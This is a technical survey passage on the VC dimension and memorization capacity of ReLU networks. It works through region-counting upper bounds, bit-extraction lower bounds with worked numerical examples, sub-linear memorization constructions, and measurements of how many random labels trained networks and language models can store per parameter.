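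Fix m inputs x₁, …, x_m and let the weights vary. In the first layer, a unit receives w·xⱼ + b for input xⱼ. The inputs are now constants, so this is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. There are mk₁ such polynomials, one for each unit and input, in W₁ variables. They divide the space of weights into at most

2(2emk₁/W₁)^W₁

regions. Inside one region, each first-layer unit is either on for a given input or off for it, whatever the exact weights.

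Within one of these regions, every first-layer output is either zero or the polynomial w·xⱼ + b. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights and adds its bias, so it receives a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the W₂ weights of the first two layers. There are mk₂ of these polynomials, so the region splits into at most 2(2emk₂·2/W₂)^W₂ smaller ones. Inside each smaller region, every unit in the first two layers stays on a single linear piece for each of the m inputs.

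The same step works for every layer, with degree i in layer i. At the last layer there is one polynomial per input, and its sign is the label. Multiplying the factors for all the layers gives

Π(m) ≤ ∏ 2(2emkᵢ·i/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ, where i runs from 1 to L.

If the network shatters the m points, 2^m is at most this product, and we can solve for m numerically. For a closed formula, Bartlett and colleagues first merge the factors with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Let R = Σ i·kᵢ, and write the sum of all the Wᵢ as L̄W. Then

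2^m ≤ 2^L · (2eRm/(L̄W))^(L̄W).

Apart from the small factor 2^L, this says that t = m/(L̄W) satisfies t ≤ log₂(2eR·t). The unknown appears on both sides, but the right-hand side grows much more slowly, so t can't be large. Trying t = log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)) shows that the inequality already fails just above this value. With the factor 2^L restored, the result for networks with more than two units is

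VC dimension ≤ L + L̄W log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

Warren's theorem applies only when there are at least as many polynomials as variables, which is true whenever m ≥ L̄W. If the VC dimension is below L̄W, the bound holds automatically because it is larger than L̄W.

Since R is at most LU and L is at most U, log R has the same order as log U, so the bound is O(L̄W log U). Because L̄ is at most L, this gives the usual form O(WL log W). Constructions in the same paper match this bound up to a constant factor, except when the depth L is almost as large as the number of weights W.

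The constant can still be large. The network with one input and two hidden units has seven parameters and VC dimension 3. It has k₁ = 2, k₂ = 1, W₁ = 4 and W₂ = 7, so the product is 4(em)^4(4em/7)^7. This exceeds 2^m up to m = 82, so the proof shows only that the VC dimension is at most 82. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that a network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLUs has VC dimension exactly n + 1, although it has 3n + 1 parameters and region counting gives only an upper bound of order n log n. For two or three inputs, there is a logarithmic gap between the paper's upper and lower bounds.

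Much of the loss occurs because the proof ignores how the polynomials are related. In the second layer, for example, it counts sign patterns as if the mk₂ polynomials could be any polynomials of degree 2, although they all share the same few first-layer weights in a particular way. It also uses the worst-case count for every region, although most regions are probably cut by far fewer surfaces.

The proof needs a fixed architecture. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) extends the bound to all networks up to a given width and depth by placing them inside a class of twice the width. The 2019 journal version of Bartlett and colleagues' proof corrects their earlier statement that the pseudodimension of a fixed architecture equals its VC dimension. The corrected version states that the pseudodimension is at most the VC dimension of a network with one more parameter and one more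 layer, because the larger network can take the comparison level as an extra input and subtract it from the output. The bounds therefore also apply to real-valued outputs, but are slightly larger.

### Why weights near the input count for more

The number L̄ is the effective depth, defined by

L̄ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L)/W.

A weight in the first layer is included in all L of the totals Wᵢ, and a weight in the last layer only in W_L. L̄ is thus the average, over all weights, of the number of layers from the weight's own layer to the output, counting both. It lies between 1 and L, close to 1 if nearly all the weights are near the output and close to L if nearly all are near the input. If the weights are spread evenly over many layers, L̄ is about L/2.

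The proof explains the difference. A first-layer weight helps determine which first-layer units are on, and it appears again in the polynomials that determine which units are on in the second layer, the third and so on. At each stage it can separate weight settings that earlier layers left in the same region. A weight in the output layer can do this only once.

For threshold units, the signals entering a layer depend on earlier weights only through a finite pattern of zeros and ones. Inside a region, each layer's polynomials therefore contain only that layer's weights. The Wᵢ then count disjoint sets of weights and sum to W, so the effective depth is 1 however many layers there are. This gives the same O(W log U) bound as Baum and Haussler's, by a different argument.

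A larger upper bound for some networks doesn't prove that their VC dimension is larger. But Bartlett and colleagues note that the networks in their own lower bound, and in the 1998 one, also have most of their parameters near the input. The upper and lower bounds therefore both suggest that VC dimension depends on where the parameters are in the network.

### A bound for networks with few units

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a bound of O(WU), which doesn't mention depth. Here they return to Goldberg and Jerrum's formulas. Sort the units so that signals only run forward. Whether the first unit is on depends on one polynomial inequality. Whether the second is on depends on one of two, according to the state of the first, and the third has four possible inequalities. For U ReLU units, counting the output unit, this makes

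1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(U−1) = 2^U − 1

inequalities, each of degree at most U + 1. Putting these numbers into 2k log₂(8eDs) bounds the VC dimension by 2W(U + log₂(U + 1) + log₂(8e)), which is O(WU).

This argument includes all combinations of unit states, even the many that never occur, so for wide networks its bound is far looser than that of the layered proof. For the 784-512-512-1 network, the bound is 1.4 billion. It is better than the layered bound when L is close to U, as in a network with one or two units per layer, because WL log U then has an extra logarithmic factor. Since a network has at least as many weights and biases as units, O(WU) also implies the O(W²) bound of 1995.

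### The bounds for the 784-512-512-1 network

To apply the main theorem of 2017 to this network, we need the running totals of its parameters. The first layer has 401,920 weights and biases, the second 262,656 and the third 513, so

W₁ = 401,920
W₂ = 401,920 + 262,656 = 664,576
W₃ = 664,576 + 513 = 665,089.

These add up to 1,731,585, and dividing by W gives an effective depth of L̄ ≈ 2.60. The layers have 512, 512 and 1 units, so

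R = 1·512 + 2·512 + 3·1 = 1,539.

Then 2eR ≈ 8,367, whose logarithm to base 2 is about 13.03. Hence 4eR log₂(2eR) ≈ 16,734 × 13.03 ≈ 218,000, and the logarithm of this is about 17.734. The bound is

3 + 1,731,585 × 17.734 ≈ 30.7 million.

Dividing by W gives about 46.2 per weight, so the counting bound WB is smaller for any format of up to 46 bits.

Some of the 30.7 million comes from the steps that produced a closed formula. The product over layers gives a better number if we solve it directly. Taking logarithms with the values above, shattering m points requires

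m ≤ 1,731,585 · log₂ m − 17.65 million,

which holds up to m ≈ 24.9 million, or 37.4 per weight.

| Upper bound for exact real weights | Value for the network | Bits per weight at which WB is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Jerrum, from running time | 3.5 trillion | 5.3 million |
| Bartlett and colleagues, from W and U | 1.4 billion | 2,079 |
| Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, by layers | 145 million | 218 |
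| Bartlett and colleagues, closed formula | 30.7 million | 46.2 |
| The same proof, solved numerically | 24.9 million | 37.4 |

At 32 bits per weight, the counting bound for this network, which is the number of weights times the bits per weight, is about 21.3 million, lower than every entry in the table. At 64 bits, the counting bound doubles to 42.6 million, and the layered proof gives a tighter bound.

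The two bounds cross at a precision of roughly L̄ log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)) bits per weight, which rises with depth. If the network had 30 hidden layers of 512 units instead of two, its effective depth would be about 16.8, and the closed formula would equal the counting bound at about 430 bits per weight. For deep networks of this shape, the counting bound is smaller at any precision in ordinary use.

The region-counting bound also assumes exact arithmetic inside the network. Real hardware rounds after each operation, and rounding is a step function much like the floor function that Goldberg and Jerrum had to exclude. The bound of 24.9 million therefore does not strictly apply to a network with 64-bit weights that rounds its intermediate results, though the counting bound of 42.6 million still does.

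## Lower bounds: labels stored in the digits of a weight, 1994 to 2026

There may be no network that reaches an upper bound of dozens of points per weight. A single linear unit shatters exactly as many points as it has parameters, and researchers often conjectured that networks of threshold units do no better, up to a constant factor. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved this with three-layer networks of W weights whose VC dimension has order W log W. Baum and Haussler's upper bound has the same order, so the maximum VC dimension of threshold networks was then known up to a constant factor.

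Maass asked how many bits of a weight are "program-bits", meaning bits that contribute to the VC dimension. In his network, the average number of program-bits per weight grows in proportion to log n. Each point is a triple (p, q, i), where p and q run from 1 to n and i runs from 1 to log₂ n, so there are n² log₂ n points. The labels that the network must produce for each pair (p, q) form a string of log₂ n bits.

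If no two values of p have the same string for a given q, the network can store the table in reverse, using one weight for each string c and each q to hold the p whose string is c. One threshold unit tests whether p is at least this weight, and another tests whether p is at most this weight. Both output 1 only if c is the right string, and later units return its i-th bit. Arbitrary labels can repeat a string, so Maass writes them as the exclusive-or of two tables without repeats, using one pair of tables for the lower half of the values of p and another for the upper half.

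All the weights are whole numbers of modest size, but the constants are poor. The network has slightly more than 16n² edges, so the points outnumber the weights only when n is at least 2^17, which requires at least about 275 billion weights.

### Depth: from W² to WL

A threshold unit sends one bit to the next layer, but a linear unit or a ReLU can send a real number with many digits. Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, used this to show that some networks have VC dimension of order W². Goldberg and Jerrum's upper bound allows a VC dimension this large, and Maass had posed the open problem of whether networks can reach it.

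Their first network mixes threshold and linear units. It stores n numbers w₁, …, wₙ, each with n binary digits after the point. The input is a pair of whole numbers (x, y) between 1 and n, and the output is the x-th digit of w_y. Any labeling of the n² pairs is possible, since we can write the labels directly into the digits. If H(z) is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the sum

w₁ + (w₂ − w₁)·H(y − 2 + ½) + … + (wₙ − wₙ₋₁)·H(y − n + ½)

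equals w_y. The first digit of a number w between 0 and 1 is H(w − ½), and 2w minus this digit leaves the remaining digits, so repeating the step gives them all.

The network shatters n² points with 19n − 13 weights. At n = 19 that is 361 points with 348 weights, and the number of points per weight grows roughly in proportion to n. Koiran and Sontag also convert binary inputs into x and y. With 20 binary inputs, about 19,500 weights are enough to compute any Boolean function of those inputs, although the truth table for one such function has 1,048,576 entries. In another version, the input is a single whole number. The result also holds for networks that use only one activation function, which can be any of a wide range that includes the standard sigmoid and ReLU.

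In these networks the depth grows with n, because each digit takes another step. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov separated depth from size in 1998. Their network stores N numbers of M digits and shatters NM points using 2M layers and 10M + N − 7 parameters. For any depth L and any W of at least 10L − 14, this gives a VC dimension of at least

⌊L/2⌋ · ⌊W/2⌋,

which has order WL. For example, 1,000 numbers of 8 digits need 1,073 parameters and 16 layers, and the network shatters 8,000 points.

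These counts are for threshold and linear units, but the same proof works for any activation function that has different limits at plus and minus infinity and a nonzero slope somewhere. A single ReLU grows without bound, but the difference σ(z) − σ(z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so ReLU networks also reach order WL, with a worse constant.

### Bit extraction with ReLUs

In 2017 the lower bound gained a logarithm. Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that some ReLU networks with at most W parameters and L layers have VC dimension at least a constant times

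WL log(W/L),

provided that L and W/L are both above some constant. Bartlett joined them for the later version. Sakurai had stated a bound of similar shape in 1998 for piecewise polynomial units, but with only an outline of the proof, and the construction uses units that square their input, which a ReLU can't do exactly.

The method is called bit extraction. Each point is a pair (j, i), where j runs from 1 to n and i from 1 to m. The network receives j as a list of n numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position j, and i in the same way as a list of m numbers. Given any labels y(j, i), write the labels for row j as the binary digits of one weight,

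a_j = 0.y(j, 1) y(j, 2) … y(j, m).

The first layer has a single unit, whose incoming weights are a₁, …, aₙ. Only input j is 1, so the unit outputs a_j. The following layers split a_j into its digits, and the last two layers return digit i. Only the weights a₁, …, aₙ depend on the labeling.

To read the first r digits of a number b between 0 and 1, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts. The part that contains b determines those digits. For r = 1 there are two parts, and the first digit is 1 if b lies in the upper half. The network therefore needs a way to test whether a number lies between two limits s and t, and Bartlett and colleagues build one from four ReLUs and a sum:

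g(x) = σ(1 − σ((s − x)/ε)) + σ(1 − σ((x − t)/ε)) − 1.

If x is between s and t, both inner ReLUs output 0, so g(x) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If x is below s by at least ε, the first inner ReLU outputs at least 1, so the first outer ReLU outputs 0 and g(x) = 0. Similarly, g(x) = 0 if x is above t by at least ε. Between these regions, g is a ramp with slope ±1/ε. The stored numbers have m digits, so they are at least 2^(−m) apart. With ε = 2^(−m−2), we can place every ramp in a gap that contains no stored number.

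The network places 2^r copies of this gadget side by side and computes each of the r digits by adding the outputs for the parts in which that digit is 1. It then multiplies b by 2^r and subtracts the whole number that the r digits represent, which leaves the remaining digits for the next block. Each block has five layers.

After k = ⌈m/r⌉ blocks, all the digits d₁, …, d_m are available. Let u₁, …, u_m be the inputs that encode i. The output is

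σ(u₁ + d₁ − 1) + … + σ(u_m + d_m − 1).

A term is 1 only if both its input and its digit are 1, so the sum equals digit i. Edges may skip layers in this kind of network, so carrying the inputs and early digits to the end requires nothing extra.

### Two weights of three digits

Take n = 2, m = 3 and r = 1, which gives six points. Suppose we want the labels 1, 0, 1 for row 1 and 0, 1, 1 for row 2. The two weights are then

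a₁ = 0.101 in binary = 5/8
a₂ = 0.011 in binary = 3/8.

Here ε = 1/32. The gadget with s = 1/2 and t = 7/8 tests whether the first digit is 1, since these are the smallest and largest three-digit numbers with that first digit.

For the point (1, 3), the first layer outputs 5/8. This is between 1/2 and 7/8, so the first digit is 1 and the remainder is 2·5/8 − 1 = 1/4. For this remainder, (s − x)/ε = (1/2 − 1/4)·32 = 8, so the first outer ReLU outputs σ(1 − 8) = 0 and the gadget outputs 0. The second digit is therefore 0 and the new remainder is 1/2. The gadget outputs 1 for 1/2, so the third digit is 1. The inputs for i = 3 are (0, 0, 1), so the last two layers compute σ(0 + 1 − 1) + σ(0 + 0 − 1) + σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which is the label we wanted.

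For row 2, the successive values are 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2, and the digits are 0, 1 and 1. Each of a₁ and a₂ can take eight values, so together they give all 64 labelings of the six points.

This example is a very poor way to save weights, because the network has 100 parameters. But nearly all of them are used for reading digits, and the same layers can read the digits of any number of stored weights.

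### How the cost scales

The general count is Theorem 9 of Bartlett and colleagues. For any positive whole numbers r, m and n, there is a ReLU network with 3 + 5k layers and

2 + n + 4m + k((11 + r)2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters that shatters mn points. With n = 1,000, m = 8 and r = 1, there are k = 8 blocks. The network has 43 layers and 2 + 1,000 + 32 + 8·28 = 1,258 parameters, and shatters 8,000 points, more than six per parameter.

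With r = 1, the number of units is proportional to m, so if n is at least m, the number of points has order WU. The O(WU) upper bound from counting unit states therefore has the right order too, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For the network with 1,258 parameters and 106 units, the explicit form of that upper bound gives about 295,000, and the layered bound gives about 889,000. The network's VC dimension is between 8,000 and 295,000. The construction that gives the lower figure varies only 1,000 of the parameters, so varying the others might increase it.

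Reading several digits per block is the new idea of 2017, and the table shows its effect for 1,000 stored weights and 43 layers.

| Digits per block (r) | Digits per stored weight (m) | Parameters | Points shattered | Steepest slope, 2^(m+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,258 | 8,000 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,530 | 16,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 24 | 2,058 | 24,000 | about 67 million |
| 4 | 32 | 3,130 | 32,000 | about 17 billion |

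Raising r by 1 adds 8,000 points but roughly doubles the size of the reading layers. At r = 4 they are twice as large as the store of labels, and the number of points per parameter has started to fall. With more stored weights, r can be larger before this happens. The reading layers need roughly L·2^r parameters, so r can grow until 2^r is close to W/L, which gives the factor log(W/L). The proof sets r to half of log₂(W/L), which keeps the reading layers a small part of the network when W/L is large. With m = rL/8, the number of points is then about WL log₂(W/L)/16.

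The result also applies to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If every input token except the last is fixed, part of a Transformer acts as an ordinary ReLU network on that token. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) uses this to extend the bound to Transformers, and combines it with a separate construction for long inputs to obtain a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L) for inputs of T tokens.

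### The precision this requires

Each stored weight needs exactly m binary digits after the point, one for each label. The gadgets also need constants of size about 2^(m+2). In the example with m = 8, a fixed-point format that holds all the parameters needs 8 bits for the fraction, 11 for the whole part and one for the sign, or 20 bits in total.

The large constants are avoidable. Nagler (2026) explains in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* that they arise because a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The stored numbers ½ − 2^(−m) and ½ are neighbors but have different first digits, so the output must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2^(−m).

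The remedy, which Nagler credits to earlier work by Ou and colleagues, is to write the labels in base 3 and never use the digit 2. Numbers that start with 0 are then at most 1/6, and numbers that start with 1 are at least 1/3. The ramp

σ(6x − 1) − σ(6x − 2)

is 0 up to 1/6 and 1 from 1/3 on, so it returns the first digit with a slope of 6, however many digits follow. Several digits can still be read at once, with slopes of order 3^r for r digits.

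The weights now need slightly more precision, because the last digit is worth 3^(−m) instead of 2^(−m). Each label therefore takes about 1.6 bits, and a tiny change in a stored weight can still flip a label. The survey *Neural Network Approximation* argues that the flexibility of ReLU networks in approximating functions reduces numerical stability, which makes it harder for an algorithm to find good parameters.

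### A limit on bit extraction

A better way of reading digits might seem to promise a better bound. Bartlett and colleagues show that it could improve the bound by at most a constant factor. If we multiply a stored weight by 2^m, we get a whole number x, and its last binary digit is x mod 2, the remainder after division by 2. A network that can return the last digit can therefore compute x mod 2 for every x from 0 to 2^m − 1. Their Theorem 5 states that any piecewise linear network that does this, even with an error just under ½, must satisfy

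m = O(L log(W/L)).

The proof counts the straight pieces of the output as a function of x. When a unit adds up its inputs, the sum bends only where one of them bends, and the ReLU then adds at most one new bend within each straight piece. Following this through the network, the number of pieces at the output is at most 12^L times the number of paths from input to output. A path uses at most one of the edges into each layer, so there are at most (2W/L)^L paths. Meanwhile x mod 2 alternates between 0 and 1, so the output has to cross ½ at least 2^m − 1 times, and a straight piece that isn't flat crosses it only once. Hence

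2^m − 1 ≤ (24W/L)^L,

which gives m ≤ L log₂(26W/L).

A network has at most W stored weights, and each can hold O(L log(W/L)) readable digits, so bit extraction can shatter at most O(WL log(W/L)) points. The constant is large enough that, with 1,258 parameters and 43 layers, the theorem allows up to 411 digits per weight, while the construction uses 8. This limit doesn't cover networks that produce their labels in some other way, so it is not an upper bound on the VC dimension.

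### The gap for very deep networks

For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the best lower bound is of order WL log(W/L) and the layered upper bound is of order WL log W. These agree up to a constant factor whenever L is at most W^0.99, because log(W/L) is then at least a hundredth of log W. When L is proportional to W, the lower bound is of order W², which matches the O(W²) upper bound. A gap remains between these two cases, when the depth is almost proportional to the number of weights.

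The gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest when the number of layers L is about W/log W, where W is the number of weights. The upper bound is then of order W², and the lower bound is smaller by a factor of log W/log log W. For a billion weights this factor is about 6, leaving constants aside. Such a network would have about 33 million layers averaging 30 weights each, so the gap matters for the theory but not for networks in use.

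Nagler's paper settles a closely related question for networks with bounded weights. It asks how well a ReLU network of a given size can approximate every smooth function of D inputs. Smoothness has a degree s. For s = 1, the function has a bounded slope, and for s = 2, its slope also changes at a bounded rate. For width N and depth L, Nagler proves that the smallest achievable worst-case error has order

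(N²L² log N)^(−s/D).

In a fully connected network of this shape, W is of order N²L, so the expression in brackets is of order WL log(W/L). This is the same order as the number of labels that bit extraction can store.

The construction divides the input space into small cells and stores the function's value and derivatives at a corner of each. There are about as many cells as readable digits, so each stored quantity can use only a constant number of digits. Storing each one separately to the required accuracy would take about log(NL) digits. Nagler instead stores differences between neighboring cells, then differences of those differences, and so on up to an order that depends on s. For a smooth function, the highest-order differences are so small that each fits in one digit in a suitable base. The network rebuilds the original values by summing the differences. Its weights can all stay below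 a fixed size.

No network with weights of that size can do better, because there aren't enough noticeably different networks to cover all the smooth functions. This holds even if the weights grow as a power of the width.

When the weights can have unlimited size, that count is infinite, so the argument uses the VC dimension instead. The functions to approximate have a small bump in each cell, pointing up or down. A class of networks that approximates all these functions closely enough can produce any labeling of the cells, so it shatters one point per cell. An upper bound on the VC dimension therefore limits how small the error can be. The known upper bounds then show that the rate is also optimal for unlimited weights, except when the depth is larger than any fixed power of the width and the width also grows.

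In that remaining case, a network with enormous weights that beat the rate would also raise the known lower bound on the VC dimension. Conversely, lowering the upper bound to order WL log(W/L) would prove that large weights don't help. Nagler lists the question as open.

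## Memorizing arbitrary data: constructions and trained networks, from 2020

The networks that shatter thousands of points with few weights do so on points chosen to fit the construction. In bit extraction, each input encodes which weight and which digit to read, information that ordinary data don't contain. To memorize N points, a single architecture must be able to produce every labeling of every set of N points of a specified kind, with weights that may depend on both the points and the labels.

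With enough parameters this is easy. In 1988 Eric Baum showed that ⌈N/d⌉ threshold units in one hidden layer can give any two-valued labels to N points in d dimensions, as long as the points are in general position. That makes about N parameters. For ReLU networks and any N distinct points, 2N + d parameters are enough, by a construction that Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, credit to Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. The network is

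f(x) = w₁σ(a·x − b₁) + … + w_Nσ(a·x − b_N).

We choose a direction a along which all the points have different positions a·x, and number the points in order of position. We then place b₁ below the first position, b₂ between the first and second, and so on. Only the first i units are active at the i-th point, so we can choose w₁ to produce the first label, then w₂ to produce the second, and so on through all N points.

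Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a ReLU network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to shatter every set of N points. More exactly, Siegel (2023) explains in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the sets a smaller network shatters are not dense among all sets of N points, so there is a set that it can't shatter even if we move every point slightly. For example, the bit-extraction network with 3,130 parameters shatters one set of 32,000 points but fails on some set of 6,262.

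Sontag's theorem doesn't apply if the network only has to memorize sets whose points are at least some distance δ apart, because those sets aren't dense. Memorizing N points with fewer than N parameters also requires the labels to come from a finite list. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, the outputs at N fixed points have to fill an N-dimensional cube. Yang and Yang point out that W weights can't do this when W is less than N, because the outputs are continuous, piecewise polynomial functions of the weights.

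### From N^(2/3) to the square root of N

A network that memorizes all separated sets of N points must shatter at least one of them, so the O(W²) upper bound on the VC dimension requires W to be at least order √N. Before 2020, every known construction used at least order N parameters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, gave the first construction that uses fewer, with O(N^(2/3) + log(1/δ)) parameters in a fixed dimension. The depth of their networks must grow with N because, at constant depth, the region-counting bound requires at least order N/log N parameters.

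A year later Vardi and colleagues closed the gap almost completely. Their Theorem 3.1 covers any N points in d dimensions that are at least δ apart and at most r from the origin, with labels from 1 to C. Let R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ. Then a ReLU network of width 12 and depth

O( √(N log N) + √(N/log N) · max(log R, log C) )

gives every point its label. If d is fixed and r, 1/δ and C grow no faster than some power of N, the network has O(√(N log N)) parameters. Memorizing every separated set therefore costs hardly more than shattering a single convenient one.

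### Project, pack and match

The construction has three stages. An example dataset has 60,000 distinct images in two classes. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels with 8-bit gray values scaled to between 0 and 1, so it lies at most 28 from the origin and at least 1/255 from any other image.

A single ReLU first projects the images onto a line. Some direction shrinks none of the nearly 1.8 billion pairwise distances by more than a factor of N²√(πd/8). After rescaling, all positions lie between 0 and R, about 1.3 × 10^16, and are at least 2 apart. No two positions therefore have the same integer part, which takes 54 bits to store.

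The next stage packs the data into long integers. It divides the points, in order along the line, into about √(N log N) groups, which in the example makes 976 groups of about 62 images. For each group j, the network has two integers as weights. The first, u_j, lists the positions in the group at 54 bits each, and the second, w_j, lists the labels in the same order, so u_j has about 3,350 bits and w_j has 62. For an input at position x, the network finds the right group, using a few layers per group, and passes on x, u_j and w_j.

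The last stage reads u_j one position at a time. For each integer part s it extracts, a small subnetwork tests whether x lies between s and s + 1. Since the positions are at least 2 apart, only one matches, and the network outputs the label at the same place in w_j. Suppose a group has two points, at positions 5.2 and 9.7, with labels 1 and 0 and 4 bits per position. Then u = 0101 1001 and w = 10. For the input at 9.7, the network extracts 5, which doesn't match, and then 9, which does, so it outputs the second digit of w, which is 0.

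The square root comes from balancing these last two stages. With k groups, finding the group takes order k layers, and searching it takes order (N/k) log R layers. When log R is of order log N, the sum is smallest near k = √(N log N).

Most of the storage is used to recognize the inputs, since each one-bit label needs a 54-bit position. For 60,000 images, the square-root construction may not save any parameters. Reading about 3,350 digits one after another takes thousands of layers with up to 156 parameters each, so the total could easily exceed the 120,784 parameters of the simple construction. The square-root construction uses fewer parameters only for larger N.

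Shallower networks need more weights. For a depth of about L, Vardi and colleagues divide the N points into N/L² subsets of L² points, build a network of depth about L for each subset, and place these networks side by side. Each network outputs zero on the points of other subsets, so the outputs sum to the right label. This takes about N/L weights, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors because the VC dimension is at most O(WL log W).

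### Memorizing with B bits per weight

The integers u_j and w_j need up to order √(N log N) bits. Long weights are unavoidable with so few parameters, because the counting bound for free wiring, O(WB + W log W), requires W to be at least about N/B. Theorem 6.2 of Vardi and colleagues gives a construction that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. For every B up to √N, they build a network of constant width with

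O( (B/√(log B)) · log R ) bits per weight and O( (N√(log B)/B) · log R ) layers,

where R is now dNCr/δ. This amounts to about N/B parameters of about B bits each.

The proof divides the N points into N/B² subsets of B² points. The square-root construction fits each subset with a subnetwork of about B layers and weights of about B bits. Vardi and colleagues connect these subnetworks one after another, and each adds its output to a running total. A subnetwork adds zero for points outside its subset, as in the version with limited depth.

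Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million points take 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits or 10,000 weights of 100 bits, so the total storage stays near N bits. Using more than √N bits per weight can't reduce the number of weights further, because the O(W²) bound holds even for exact real weights. The factor log R limits how short the weights can be, because some weight has to store at least one position. A position takes 54 bits in the image example, so the construction as it stands doesn't fit those images into a network with 32-bit weights.

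### How close the points can be

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues gives about √N parameters only when log(1/δ) is of order log N. Siegel proved that if δ is below e^(−cN), for some constant c, a ReLU network needs at least N/6 parameters to shatter every δ-separated set of N points.

The proof places T evenly spaced points on a line and groups them into neighboring pairs. Choose any N/2 of the pairs and label the two points in each pair 1 and 0. A network that memorizes all sets with distance 1/T must manage every such choice. But for fixed weights, the output of a ReLU network changes sign at most M times along a line, where M depends on the widths of the layers, so it can have the required labels on at most M pairs. By comparing the number of choices with the number that one setting of the weights can serve, Siegel finds that the network must give the T points at least

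(T/4M)^(N/2)

different labelings. Region counting, on the other hand, allows at most about (KT)^W, where K depends only on the architecture. As T grows, the two are compatible only if W is at least N/2, which is essentially Sontag's bound. Since M and K are at most exponential in the size of the network, a T exponential in N is large enough to require N/6.

Yang and Yang cover the range between these cases. With two labels, their lower bound on the number of weights has order min(N, log(1/δ) + √N). For a fixed dimension, they construct networks of constant width with about √(N log(1/δ)) weights. The table shows the values of both formulas for a million points, ignoring constant factors.

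| Minimum distance δ | Weights needed, at least | Weights that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| e^(−1,000) | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| e^(−100,000) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| e^(−1,000,000) | 1 million | 1 million |

At intermediate distances the right order is still unknown. This matters little for stored data, because telling apart two numbers at distance e^(−1,000) takes more than 1,400 binary digits. Inputs in ordinary formats are much closer to the case in the first row.

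Yang and Yang's construction also works for wider networks, whenever

width² · depth² · log(width)

has order N(log(1/δ) + log C). A wider network can read several positions and labels at the same time. Doubling the width cuts the depth to slightly less than half, but the number of weights is about width² × depth, so it nearly doubles. Deep and narrow networks thus need the fewest weights.

Memorization can require more parameters if the network must also give the right label throughout a ball around each point. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the ball's radius as a fraction ρ of the largest radius at which balls with different labels stay disjoint. About √N parameters are still enough for ρ up to 1/(5N√d), or one part in 8.4 million for the 60,000 images. For larger ρ, some data sets require a first hidden layer of width at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d).

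### Random labels in trained networks

Vardi et al. and Yang and Yang choose the weights by hand and leave open whether gradient descent can find such networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio et al., 2016) showed that standard networks can be trained to fit random labels, and later experiments measured how many they can fit.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the capacity of trained networks, meaning the largest sample that a network fits perfectly. They tested fully connected networks, the kind closest to the theorems, along with convolutional networks and vision transformers. They trained each network on a small sample until it fit perfectly, then started again from new random weights with a larger sample. To make sure that training had not stopped too early, they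 checked that the loss had settled at a minimum, and after a failure they tried three more random seeds. Most of the experiments used a synthetic set of 20 million images in ten classes.

With random labels, the networks fit far fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. They fit more inputs when random noise replaced the images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that noisy inputs are easier to separate because they lie far apart in high dimensions. In the theorems, the same separation allows smaller networks to memorize the data.

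Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many places in an image, fit more random labels per parameter than fully connected ones. They also gained more from extra depth than from extra width, as the bounds of order WL suggest. A failed training run doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist, so these capacities are only lower limits on what the architectures can represent.

The same paper compares convolutional networks of equal total storage, one with 32-bit weights and one with four times as many 8-bit weights, and finds that they have similar capacity. The 8-bit network fit about one random label for every four parameters. If there were ten classes, as in the main experiments, each label carried 3.3 bits, so the network stored roughly 0.8 bits per 8-bit weight.

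Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, also used convolutional networks, on up to 50,000 small photographs. They varied the width and the number of images, N, and stopped each run at perfect training accuracy or after 100 passes through the data. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the required width grew roughly as N^0.4 for random labels and as N^0.5 to N^0.7 for random pixels. The number of weights is about proportional to the square of the width, so the required number of weights grew roughly as N^0.8 for random labels and as N^1 to N^1.4 for random pixels.

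That is far from √N, but the depth stayed fixed in these runs, and at fixed depth the VC bounds eventually require nearly linear growth. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training could find a network whose size grows as √N, since such a network has to get deeper as N grows. Training was also limited to 100 passes, so the results partly measure how fast the networks train. Attri and Guth found that a network needs fewer passes per image when the data set is larger, even if all the labels are random, so it doesn't simply store each image independently.

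### Bits per parameter in language models

The most precise measurements come from Transformer language models, which differ from plain ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply signals by one another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that the models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They stored the same amount with 8-bit weights, or about a quarter of the bits available.

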